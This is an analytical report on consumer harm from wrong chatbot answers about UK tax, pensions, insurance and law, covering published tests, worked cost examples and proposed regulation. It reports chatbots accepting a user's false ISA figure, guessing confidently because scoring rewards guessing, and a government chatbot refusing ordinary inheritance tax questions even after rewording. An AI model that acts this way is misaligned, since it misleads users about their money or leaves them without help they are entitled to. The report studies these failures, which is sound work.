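# Wrong AI Advice on Law, Insurance and Personal Finance: Consumer Harm and Proposed Regulation

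## What counts as advice, and how a wrong answer becomes a loss

People ask AI chatbots about tax, pensions, debts, insurance claims and legal disputes, and some of the answers are wrong. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may overpay tax or miss the deadline for an appeal. They may then have nobody to claim compensation from, because legislators designed the rules protecting clients of financial advisers and lawyers for licensed people and firms. Regulators, courts and parliaments are now working out what duties, if any, AI companies should have, and which should fall on the banks, insurers and public bodies that offer chatbots to their customers.

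Different kinds of chatbot have quite different legal positions. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, helps with any subject, and its maker does not offer it as a financial or legal service. A firm's own chatbot is one that a bank, insurer, airline or public body offers to customers in its own name. Companies also sell specialist tools for a single job, such as preparing a tax return or investing savings. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. In the notes to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, its release about a July 2026 survey, the FCA says that it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but that a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit.

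The same language model can power all of these products, and the products have started to merge. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, cites financial firms that have placed their own apps inside ChatGPT. A customer using one of these apps may not know whether the firm, the model's maker or the platform is responsible for a mistake.

### Information, guidance and regulated advice

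In everyday English all of this is advice, but UK financial regulation uses the word more narrowly, as a pension withdrawal illustrates. In this hypothetical example, a 58-year-old who earns £30,000 a year wants to take cash from a £60,000 defined contribution pension, whose value depends on contributions and investment performance.

Information is a statement of fact, such as that up to 25% of a pension pot can be taken out tax free. The FCA discusses a very similar example in its handbook and concludes that a firm is generally not giving regulated advice if it mentions the 25% rule without pushing the customer towards any product.

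Guidance goes further and lays out the choices. The saver could cash in the whole pot now, withdraw the money over several years, buy an annuity (a guaranteed income) or leave the pot alone, each with different tax consequences. In another of its examples, the FCA lets a firm point out that cashing in the whole pot would lead to a large tax bill. This generally doesn't count as regulated advice as long as the firm explains the other options neutrally and leaves the decision to the customer.

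Regulated advice is a recommendation that the law lets only authorised people give. If a firm advises a particular saver to take the lump sum, or to leave the pot untouched for now, the FCA counts that as a personal recommendation. The Money and Pensions Service's *Advice and guidance*, a page for people who help others with money, distinguishes guidance, which covers what you could do, from advice, which covers what you should do.

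A conversation can cross that line in one message. If the saver reads a neutral list of options and types "so which would you pick?", any direct reply is a recommendation. The FCA already treats one-to-one conversations as more likely than online forms to leave customers believing they have had advice, partly because a firm has less control over a conversation. It was writing about human staff on the telephone or in person, but a chatbot's conversations are also hard to control, and it can reach as many people as an online form.

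Since April 2026 the UK has had a tier between guidance and advice, called targeted support. According to MoneyHelper, the government-backed guidance service, an authorised provider can suggest, usually for free, what is likely to be right for a group of people of similar age and circumstances, but it does not consider everything about the individual. Other countries draw these boundaries differently. In legal services, many jurisdictions let anyone publish what the law is but reserve some legal work, often including advice on a person's own case, for licensed lawyers.

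### What the client of a licensed adviser has

The distinction matters in practice when the answer turns out badly. A regulated adviser owes the client a duty of suitability, which means the recommendation must fit the client's circumstances, aims and tolerance for risk. The adviser therefore has to ask questions. For instance, if the 58-year-old is still paying into a pension, some kinds of partial withdrawal will reduce how much they can later contribute with tax relief. An adviser who never asked about contributions would struggle to defend recommending such a withdrawal.

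If the advice was unsuitable, the client can complain to the firm and ask for compensation, according to MoneyHelper. If the firm refuses, the Financial Ombudsman Service will look at the complaint for free. The firm must have professional indemnity insurance, so there is normally money to pay an award, and a separate scheme compensates customers of firms that have failed. A solicitor's client in England and Wales has similar protection through the solicitor's duty of reasonable care, compulsory insurance and the Legal Ombudsman. Insurance cover is less consistent elsewhere, and most US states do not require lawyers to have any.

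People who rely on free guidance have much less protection. They cannot complain to the provider that a decision proved unsuitable, since the decision was theirs. But the provider is still responsible for the accuracy and quality of what it told them, according to the Money and Pensions Service.

A general-purpose chatbot may give a user what reads like a personal recommendation, but the user has weaker protection than someone reading a leaflet. Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, warned in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that people who took advice from unregulated AI platforms are unlikely to be able to rely on the service if the advice was wrong. Their remaining option is to sue the AI company at their own expense.

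### Why a language model can be confidently wrong

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers fit the model to a vast body of text, and it then writes a reply by predicting one word after another. This procedure doesn't check whether a statement is true, but it works as well as it does because true statements are often the likely ones.

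Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that some falsehoods follow from the procedure even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares two tasks: writing a correct answer, and judging whether a given answer is correct. The second is in a sense easier, so a model's failures at judging put a floor under its failures at writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

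Here δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and is small after the first stage of training. For example, no pattern links a name to a birthday, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, and the misjudgement rate approaches one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every correct one, so the middle term is tiny. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore close to 100%, unless the model replies "I don't know". A related result covers facts that appear only rarely in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after the first stage.

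Law and finance contain both kinds of fact. A national tax threshold appears on thousands of web pages, while the notice period in one insurer's superseded policy booklet may appear on one or none. If the argument carries over, errors should be concentrated among the obscure facts, where users are also least likely to spot them.

Developers then tune the model into an assistant, and could in principle tune it to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score. If each wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.4. In one trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large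 Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The trial took place in May 2025 without web search, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often today's products fail.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of sample replies, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes. This training rewards a confident tone whether or not the content justifies it.

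Two further causes are particular to this subject. The first is that rules change. Most people in the UK can draw a private pension from the age of 55, and years of web pages repeat that number. On 6 April 2028 the age rises to 57. A model that learned from older text will go on giving 55, in the same tone, after the change.

Most chatbots now have web search, which fetches pages that match the question so the model can base its answer on them. This helps a good deal with changes of this sort, but not when the page is out of date or concerns another country. Sadeddine and colleagues note that chatbots with search have also attributed invented statements to real sources.

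The second is missing facts. The saver asks, "How much tax will I pay if I take my pension?" but doesn't mention their salary, their other pension, or that they live in Scotland, where income tax bands differ. A human adviser has to ask about these. A chatbot may ask too, but it can also assume typical values and give a figure to the pound. That figure may be correct for someone in different circumstances, and a test that uses only fully specified questions will not detect this kind of error.

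### Fluency and calibration

A clear and confident explanation from a human professional is some evidence of competence, since people who don't know a subject well tend to hesitate or be vague. Clear and confident AI text does not provide this evidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that fabricated content is written in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and that users mistake polish for reliability.

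Users need calibration, the match between how confident an answer is and how often answers of that confidence are right. If about 90 in 100 of the answers a system gives with 90% confidence are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if 65 are, it is overconfident. Calibration is different from accuracy. A chatbot that was right only 60% of the time, and attached "60% sure" to each reply, would be a poor tax adviser but a fairly safe one, because its users would know to check.

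The evidence on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since choosing from a list of options is very different from writing several paragraphs about someone's pension. Even if a model has a usable internal signal of its uncertainty, that signal helps the customer only when the wording reflects it, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably express their uncertainty.

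### From a wrong answer to a loss

Most wrong answers cause no loss. A wrong answer leads to a loss only if the user fails to notice the error, acts on the answer and loses money or a legal right as a result, and nobody compensates for the loss. Researchers call accepting or acting on a wrong AI answer overreliance.

Suppose the saver asks whether the timing of withdrawals affects the tax and is told that it doesn't. The saver believes this and withdraws all £60,000 in one tax year. A quarter is tax free. The other £45,000 is taxed on top of a £30,000 salary, so more than half of it falls in the 40% band. At the rates that apply outside Scotland, the tax on it is about £13,900. Withdrawing £20,000 a year for three years would have kept everything in the 20% band and reduced the tax to about £9,000. The wrong answer has cost the saver roughly £4,900, and no ombudsman will consider a complaint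 about it.

The probability that the whole sequence occurs is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The shares below are invented only to show the arithmetic, and each applies only to the cases remaining after the previous step.

| Step | Invented share | Cases left from 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 10% | 10,000 |
| The user does not notice | 60% | 6,000 |
| The user acts on it | 25% | 1,500 |
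| Money or a right is lost | 40% | 600 |
| Nobody compensates | 95% | 570 |

On these figures, about one question in 175 ends in an uncompensated loss, a risk most users would probably accept. At ten million questions a year, that is about 57,000 losses. If the error rate fell tenfold, to 1%, and use grew tenfold, the total would be the same.

The steps also affect one another. As chatbots get better, people may reasonably stop checking their answers. If the error rate halves to 5%, but the share of errors that go unnoticed rises to 90% and the share of those that people act on rises to 40%, the result is 684 losses per 100,000 questions, more than before. Experiments would have to test whether users behave this way, but the example shows that a chatbot's error rate alone doesn't determine how much harm it does.

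The table omits two features of real losses. First, a popular chatbot can repeat one mistake to everyone who asks the same question, whereas human advisers' mistakes vary. Second, some losses go unrecorded. A person wrongly told that they do not qualify for a benefit or have no claim against an insurer never applies or files a claim, and will not appear in any count of complaints.

### What people would do otherwise

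All of these losses are measured against the user getting the right answer, which most people would not have got anyway. According to Mills, 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. Price is one reason. MoneyHelper says advisers often charge £100 to £350 an hour, or typically 1% to 3% of the money invested, which for the saver's £60,000 would be £600 to £1,800 at the outset. The UK government's *Targeted Support Policy Note* records that people first draw on most pension pots at FCA-regulated firms without taking advice or guidance. In the FCA's 2024 survey of people's finances, 75% of those asked about this had no clear plan for taking their pension money.

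Against that background, even an imperfect chatbot can do a lot of good. Imagine 100 savers about to cash in their whole pots, on the same figures as before. If 90 of them ask a chatbot, get a correct account of the tax and spread the withdrawals, they keep about £440,000 between them. The ten who get a wrong answer cash in as planned and are no worse off for having asked. The harm falls on a different group, people who would have left the pot alone or gone to someone competent if a wrong answer hadn't changed their minds. Weighing the good against the harm requires knowing the size of both groups, which testing a chatbot's answers doesn't measure.

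For some questions, people who don't use a chatbot can still get free help. MoneyHelper will explain pension options by telephone, and charities such as Citizens Advice give guidance on money, though none of them will tell the saver which option to pick. Targeted support comes closer to that, but it covers only defined contribution pensions and investments, and not every provider offers it. Chatbots compete most clearly with good free help on debt. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had gone to a general-purpose chatbot first, received incorrect information, and then had to be steered back to a safer course. Correcting them may not be enough, since misinformation can still affect people's decisions after they have heard the right answer.

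## Tests of chatbot answers on tax, savings, debt and insurance

How often chatbots answer wrongly is easier to measure than any other step between a consumer's question and a loss. In an answer test, researchers put set questions to chatbots and have the replies marked by experts or against an answer key, with no real users involved. British organisations have published several such tests on household finances since late 2025. In one, 11% of answers were judged potentially harmful, while in another 57% failed. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the answers were marked.

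### The two Which? tests

In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 common questions to six AI tools, and published the scores that November. The tools were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its search results, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, and Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Testers worked from a UK internet address and used a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility mostly meant putting clear warnings next to risky suggestions.

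In a narrower test in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions on pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release, tax and mortgages. Its experts scored each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria: accuracy, honesty, relevance and usefulness, clarity and context, and ethical responsibility. They adapted part of this scheme from HELM, a Stanford University framework for evaluating language models.

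| Tool | Overall, 2025 (40 questions) | Overall, 2026 (15 questions) | Accuracy, 2026 | Ethical responsibility, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy counted for only a fifth of the points in 2026, so a wrong answer that was neatly laid out could still get a fairly high score. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right, and neither set of scores gives the share of answers that contained a serious mistake.

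The ranking deserves little weight. Perplexity went from first place to joint last between the two tests, which used different questions and slightly different criteria. In a 15-question test, one question can move a tool's score by almost seven points, and only eight points separated the best tool from the worst. In 2025, Google displayed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? scaled up the AI Overviews score, in effect assuming that the tool would have done equally well on the other 12. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that, on questions both Google tools answered, Gemini did better on money and AI Overviews did better on law and health.

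Google objected that the 15 queries in the 2026 test were not a representative sample. That is a fair criticism of the percentages, which are poor evidence of how often chatbots make serious errors, but the individual answers are still good evidence that ordinary questions can produce such errors. Josh Wilson, the data journalist who ran the test, defended it in an interview with Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?*. He called the results a snapshot, but argued that if Which? could get these answers then anyone could, and that the scope for harm would be huge even if only one user in 20 got them.

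The tools did well on questions that the web already answers clearly. The three questions with the highest combined scores were about tips for paying off debt, how equity release works (it lets older homeowners borrow against or sell part of their home) and how much the state pension is worth. Several tools also asked for missing facts when Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including the salary and deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews asked only for the salary.

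### How Saturn reached 57%

The largest of these tests is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September. Saturn is a London company that sells AI software to financial advisers, and it serves more than 750 advice firms, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, producing 10,890 answers. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. Saturn excluded one retired model from the headline figures, and the other 17 passed 43% of the time on average.

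To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn had listed for that question. One omission meant a fail. This kind of marking produces low scores even for answers that are mostly right. Suppose a model gets each required point right 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent of one another:

pass rate = 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of required points

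If each required point independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer that needs eight points passes 43% of the time, and one that needs 20 passes 12% of the time. Saturn's average pass rates were 43% on all questions and 12% on the hard ones, which it defined as multi-part scenarios with interacting tax rules and precise figures. The example shows that a 57% failure rate is compatible with mostly correct answers. It doesn't show that the models got 90% of the points right, because the numbers of points were chosen to match Saturn's results and real mistakes tend to cluster.

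Saturn's breakdown of the failures shows a similar pattern. Randall reports that 37.1% of them were answers that were incomplete in a way no other category covered, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. If each failed answer received one label, about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing and about 25% failed for other reasons. Invented rules account for 6.1% of failures, or between three and four in every 100 answers, and out-of-date guidance for 2.3%, or about one in 100.

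The largest category, incomplete answers, is therefore also the vaguest, because markers can reasonably disagree about what a complete answer must contain. The models passed only 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which tested general financial literacy and needed no calculation. Which?'s experts, however, found chatbots good at simple explanations and gave Gemini 90 out of 100 for its account of equity release. The most likely reason for the difference is that Saturn's checklist was stricter, though its easy questions may also have been harder.

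Strict marking is defensible, since an answer that omits a deadline can cost someone as much as one that gets it wrong. But much of the coverage mistakenly summarised the result as chatbots being "wrong" 57% of the time. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the findings, because free chatbots compete with the advisers who buy its software. Its chief executive, Amal Jolly, used them to call for the FCA to regulate AI. None of this makes the results false, but it is a good reason to check how the answers were marked before repeating the headline.

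Every model faced the same checklist, so the comparisons between models are more informative than the average. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. The worst, the free Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82%. Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* adds that free models failed 93% of the hardest questions. People who can't afford an adviser are probably also less likely to pay for a chatbot, so they may get the weakest answers.

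PensionBee, an online pension provider, assessed whether an answer could lead someone to lose money or make a mistake they cannot undo, which is closer to what matters to a saver than Saturn's measure. Actuarial Post's *One in ten AI pension answers could be potentially harmful* reports that 57 of 539 answers, or 11%, could. Most of the 57 were factually accurate but left out important information, used unclear language or missed relevant context. PensionBee also competes for savers' attention, and "potentially harmful" is a judgement too. Both companies found that omission was the most common failing, but Saturn's rate of problem answers is about five times PensionBee's, so an estimate of national losses based on it would be about five times as high.

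### The kinds of error

In the 2026 Which? test, Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer with a £10,000 taxable gain on shares now owes £2,400, up from £2,000 under the old rates. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and referred someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed.

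In *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin describes a similar problem with the free version of ChatGPT on 10 March 2026. The chatbot gave £85,000 as the limit on cover from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which protects deposits when a bank fails. The limit had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. The chatbot repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked again, and gave the right one only after he told it to reveal its source, which few people would think to do unless they already had doubts. This error is fairly harmless, since a saver who believes it will spread their money across more banks than necessary. If the limit had fallen, the same kind of mistake could have left savings unprotected.

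In the 2025 test, Which? asked a question that overstated the ISA allowance: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account in which savings and investments grow tax-free, and the most anyone can pay in is £20,000 a year. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the £25,000 and based their advice on it. Meta AI handled this question better than ChatGPT and Copilot, although it had the lowest overall score in the test.

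ChatGPT may have got the ISA question wrong even though it could state the correct limit. When Jenkin asked it six months later where to put a £25,000 lump sum, without mentioning an allowance, it suggested £20,000 in a cash ISA and the other £5,000 in an ordinary savings account. OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime, so the comparison is only rough. But a chatbot can be able to state a rule and still fail to apply it when the user has confidently stated something else, and a test made up only of questions without mistakes in them would miss this.

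Which? found that answers tended to be about the United States unless the question mentioned the UK. A question about investment tips, for example, produced very American replies. Laughlin reports that the tools also commonly overlooked differences between the UK's nations, particularly on legal questions. Such a mistake could be expensive for a homebuyer. Someone replacing their main home with a £500,000 house would pay £15,000 in stamp duty in England at 2025–26 rates, but £23,350 in Scotland, which has its own tax. A buyer in Edinburgh who budgeted from the English figure would be £8,350 short.

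**Omitted conditions.** GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot, has left important conditions out of its tax answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford an adviser, asked it whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a state benefit towards heating costs. The chatbot said no. But repayment depends on total taxable income, and the tax authority, HMRC, takes back the whole payment from anyone with more than £35,000. Someone who had £2,500 of taxable interest on top of the pension would therefore have to repay it all. The chatbot also failed to explain that giving away an asset can trigger capital gains tax as if the owner had sold it at market value.

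When Which? asked the same chatbot about tax for landlords, the answer correctly described the first £1,000 of rent as tax free but omitted that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. For example, a landlord with £10,000 of rent and £4,000 of allowable expenses has a taxable profit of £6,000 after deducting the expenses. A landlord who also claimed the allowance would declare £5,000 and, at the 20% rate, underpay by £200.

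GOV.UK Chat made these omissions even though it works from the government's own pages, which keeps out forum posts and foreign websites. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* notes that this reduces misinformation from outside sources but does not rule out incomplete answers. The article also reports that, when asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold, warned that other factors might still require a return and explained how else HMRC could collect the tax.

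GOV.UK Chat also refused to answer some questions. A Which? writer who asked about inheritance tax got replies such as "I cannot give advice", even after rewording the question. A chatbot that refused every question would get full marks on a test that counted only factual errors. Someone who gets a refusal may ask a general-purpose chatbot instead.

Some chatbot answers cited weak sources. ChatGPT cited a discussion on Reddit, a forum where anyone can post, in an answer about council tax reductions. AI Overviews supported its investing answer with a video in which an American enthusiast promoted shares. Links to companies that charge for a free service are worse than these citations, which readers can at least check. When asked in 2025 how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to refund companies alongside the free government service. Which? says these companies are notorious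 for high fees and that it has seen reports of some submitting fraudulent claims. Ordinary search engines have the same problem, as Which? acknowledges, although they usually label paid links.

Laughlin was surprised by how rarely the tools recommended consulting a professional on legal and financial questions. Most displayed a general notice that AI can make mistakes, but the same notice appears under good and bad answers and doesn't indicate which questions need a professional.

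This matters most for debt. Tips on paying off debt were among the best answers in the Which? test, but Saturn counted debt answers among the most dangerous because some models recommended clearing the debts with the highest interest first. That is standard advice for someone with a steady income and two credit cards, but it can be disastrous for someone behind on rent or council tax, because those creditors can evict a tenant or send bailiffs, whatever the interest rate. Both findings can be true because a good generic answer to a generic question can still be wrong for a person in trouble, who needs different advice, preferably with the number of a free debt charity.

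### What a tax error costs

The ISA mistake attracted the most press attention, but it would cost a saver fairly little. Suppose a saver follows the advice and pays £25,000 into cash ISAs in 2025–26. They would need at least two providers, because any one provider should refuse to take more than £20,000. At 4.2%, the top one-year rate in Jenkin's comparison, the extra £5,000 earns £210 in a year, and HMRC can tax that interest. A higher-rate taxpayer who has already used their ordinary tax-free allowance for interest would owe £84, and a basic-rate taxpayer in the same position would owe £42. Many savers would owe nothing, because the ordinary allowance would cover the interest. The main harm is likely to be the nuisance of corresponding with HMRC.

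Pension errors can be far more expensive. Saturn reported that one answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax rules could have led to a £17,500 charge. Exceeding the limits on contributions is one way to incur a charge that large. Most people can have up to £60,000 a year paid into pensions before a tax charge applies. Once someone starts drawing taxable income flexibly from a defined contribution pension, the limit on further payments into such pensions usually drops to £10,000.

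Imagine a well-paid consultant who has made such a withdrawal, asks a chatbot how much can still go in, and gets the answer £60,000. The consultant and their employer then pay in £53,750 between them:

excess = £53,750 − £10,000 = £43,750

charge at 40% = £43,750 × 0.4 = £17,500

Saturn's own scenario may have involved a different rule, but the example shows that one wrong number about pensions can cost about 200 times as much as the ISA error does, even for the higher-rate taxpayer. A test would count each error as one failed answer. Weighting errors by their likely cost would measure consumer harm much better than a pass rate does, but it would require assumptions about who asks the question and what they do next.

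### Insurance

Both Which? tests included only a few insurance questions. In the 2025 test, ChatGPT wrongly said that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. The law requires it only for people who need a visa, and UK residents generally don't. Someone misled by this answer would buy a policy that they should probably have anyway.

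Which? found a more dangerous mistake in its 2026 test. It asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions and deliberately didn't mention the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini both replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is an American convention. Which? says UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years.

The Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 determines what such an error costs a British customer. The Act doesn't require customers to volunteer information, but they must take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions accurately. If a customer carelessly gives a wrong answer, the insurer's rights depend on what it would have done had it known the truth. If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

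payment = claim × (premium paid ÷ premium the insurer would have charged)

Suppose a traveller had treatment for a heart condition 14 months ago. When the insurer asks about existing medical conditions, the traveller, having read that only the last 180 days count, answers "none" and pays £60 for a policy that would otherwise have cost £150. The traveller then falls ill abroad and receives a £30,000 hospital bill. The insurer pays £30,000 × (60 ÷ 150), or £12,000, so the traveller, who saved £90 on the premium, must pay the other £18,000.

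The result could be worse. If the insurer would have covered the trip but excluded heart conditions, it can refuse to pay the hospital bill for a heart attack. If it would have refused to insure the traveller at all, it can reject every claim and return the £60 premium. If it can show that the traveller answered dishonestly or recklessly, it can reject every claim and will usually keep the premium.

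The harm also depends partly on how well the insurer has written its form. If the form asks about "any treatment in the last two years", the traveller would probably notice the chatbot's mistake. A vaguer form would not reveal it, but under the Act, whether a customer took reasonable care depends partly on how clear the insurer's question was. A traveller misled by a vague form might therefore still get the full £30,000, perhaps after a complaint to the ombudsman.

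Several tests are devoted to insurance, but they concentrate on professional work. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) presents a set of 14,430 questions from China's Central University of Finance and Economics. Models specialised for insurance did better than general-purpose ones, but all were weak at actuarial work, writing marketing copy that complies with the rules, and reasoning towards decisions. *INSEva* (2025) is another broad test of insurance knowledge, exclusively in Chinese. *InsClaimBench* (2026) examines how models decide claims, which is the insurer's side of a dispute.

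Few tests seem to include the questions policyholders ask, such as whether their policy covers a burst pipe or whether an insurer can rely on a particular exclusion. Such tests would be harder to build than tax tests. Everyone in England faces the same capital gains tax rates, but cover for a burst pipe depends on the wording of the individual policy, so testers would have to supply the policy with each question.

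Chatbots may make more errors on insurance than on budgeting. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) trained a small language model on personal finance and tested it on 504 questions from Reddit. The model made factual errors most often on tax and insurance, where rules differ between jurisdictions, and least often on budgeting and debt management. For instance, it invented grant programmes and quoted old tax bands. It is much smaller than the models behind popular chatbots, so they are more likely to share its pattern of errors than its error rate.

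### How far the scores apply to real use

These percentages all depend on the choice of questions. Which? took its 15 from popular searches, so they reflect what people ask, but popular topics are also the ones the web covers best. Saturn included complex tax problems that most people rarely face. On its figures, someone who asks nine easy questions for every hard one would get a passing answer about 50% of the time, and someone who asks only hard questions would get one 12% of the time. Even if Saturn had drawn its 121 questions at random from everything people ask, a model's score would have a margin of error of up to about nine percentage points either way. Repeating each question five times shows how consistent a model is but does little to narrow that margin.

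Results also depend on the chatbot's version and settings. OpenAI told Which? that it got different results when it ran the 2026 questions with web search switched on. Companies often make this reply, and it has some force, because search helps most with the outdated rates and limits that the testers caught. But many people use a free chatbot on its default settings, so testing those settings measures what they are likely to get. A paid-for model with search is a better test of what the technology can do. Saturn's 14-point gap between free and paid-for models suggests that the results of these two kinds of test can differ a lot.

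Test results also depend partly on chance. Jenkin asked ChatGPT the same savings question on several occasions and got different information and different sources each time. A test that asks a question only once can therefore pick up a rare error or miss a common one.

Models also change faster than the tests. When Which? published its first results, OpenAI pointed to GPT-5 as its newest default model. By Saturn's test in September 2026, the ChatGPT models were from the 5.6 series, and AI companies have released newer ones since. The Which? scores can't show whether the answers are improving, and Saturn's cover a single moment. The simplest way to find out would be to put one fixed set of consumer finance questions to successive models and publish the scores, but nobody appears to have done this. Testers would have to update the answer key every year, because some answers that were right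 in 2025 are wrong now.

A comparison with human answers would also help. Under Saturn's rule, a qualified adviser replying by email without notes would surely fail some of the 121 questions, and so would a careful person with a search engine and half an hour. Without their scores, it is hard to say whether 43% is worse than the result from sources people would otherwise use.

Finally, the testers wrote their questions knowing what the answer should contain. A real user may leave out an important fact, or may ask a follow-up that exposes a mistake. Most of the published results cover a chatbot's reply to a question framed by an expert, although Which? supplied a salary and a deposit for the mortgage question when a chatbot asked for them. Testing this way probably makes chatbots look better on problems that depend on personal circumstances. It may make them look worse on simple problems,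 where a user could have asked for whatever was missing.

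## Tests of personalised saving and investment recommendations

Testers can check a chatbot's answer about a tax threshold against the correct figure, but there is no single correct figure for how much of someone's savings should be in stocks. Two competent advisers could reasonably suggest different amounts to the same client. Such advice can still be bad if, for example, it ignores the client's need for the money next year, or changes a great deal when the client describes their attitude to risk slightly differently.

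Researchers have compared chatbots' saving and investment recommendations with economic theory and with the suitability standard that regulated advisers must meet. They have also checked whether the same person gets the same recommendation twice. The recommendations fit the theory fairly well, and following them would probably give most people better financial habits than they have now. Chatbots are much worse at using everything a client tells them.

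### Ways to judge advice without an answer key

In economics, life cycle theory describes how people should save and invest to keep a steady standard of living. Their income usually rises, may stop for a while if they lose their job, and falls at retirement. So they should save while working, keep a reserve for emergencies, and spend their savings in old age.

The theory also covers how much risk to take. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton derived a simple rule:

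proportion in stocks = expected return above cash ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

If stocks return five percentage points more than cash, their volatility is 18% (a variance of 0.0324) and the investor's risk aversion is 5, a moderate value, the rule gives a stock share of about 31%. But the rule applies to all of a person's wealth, including future wages. For most people these wages are steadier than stocks, so they work a little like a bond.

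Under the rule, a 30-year-old with $50,000 saved and future wages worth $500,000 today should hold about $170,000 in stocks. That is more than the savings, so all of the savings should go into stocks. A 60-year-old with the same attitude to risk, $400,000 saved and future wages worth $150,000 today has the same total wealth and should also hold about $170,000 in stocks, but that is only 42% of the savings.

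The exact percentages depend on assumptions that economists dispute. Doubling the assumed risk aversion, for example, would halve the 31%. The theory is more useful for broad principles, such as owning diversified stock funds, holding less in stocks later in life, and building up a reserve.

Ross and Lo (2026) point out in *One Size Fits None* that to judge suitability, an adviser must consider both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it. Someone may be willing to put next year's house deposit into stocks even though they can't afford to lose it. A rule that ignores when the client needs the money is therefore inadequate, whatever the ideal portfolio may be.

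Testing advice for consistency requires the fewest assumptions. If a person's circumstances and preferences haven't changed, the advice they get shouldn't change much either. Consistent advice isn't necessarily good, though, since a chatbot that told everyone to hold 50% in stocks would pass this test.

### Better habits than most people have

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough comparison of AI advice with life cycle theory. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 sets of messages. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the questions 27 words each. Only a third of the descriptions contained a dollar amount.

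They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 89. For each year of each life, their program picked messages written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. Randomly drawn market returns, pay changes and job losses then determined the person's situation a year later.

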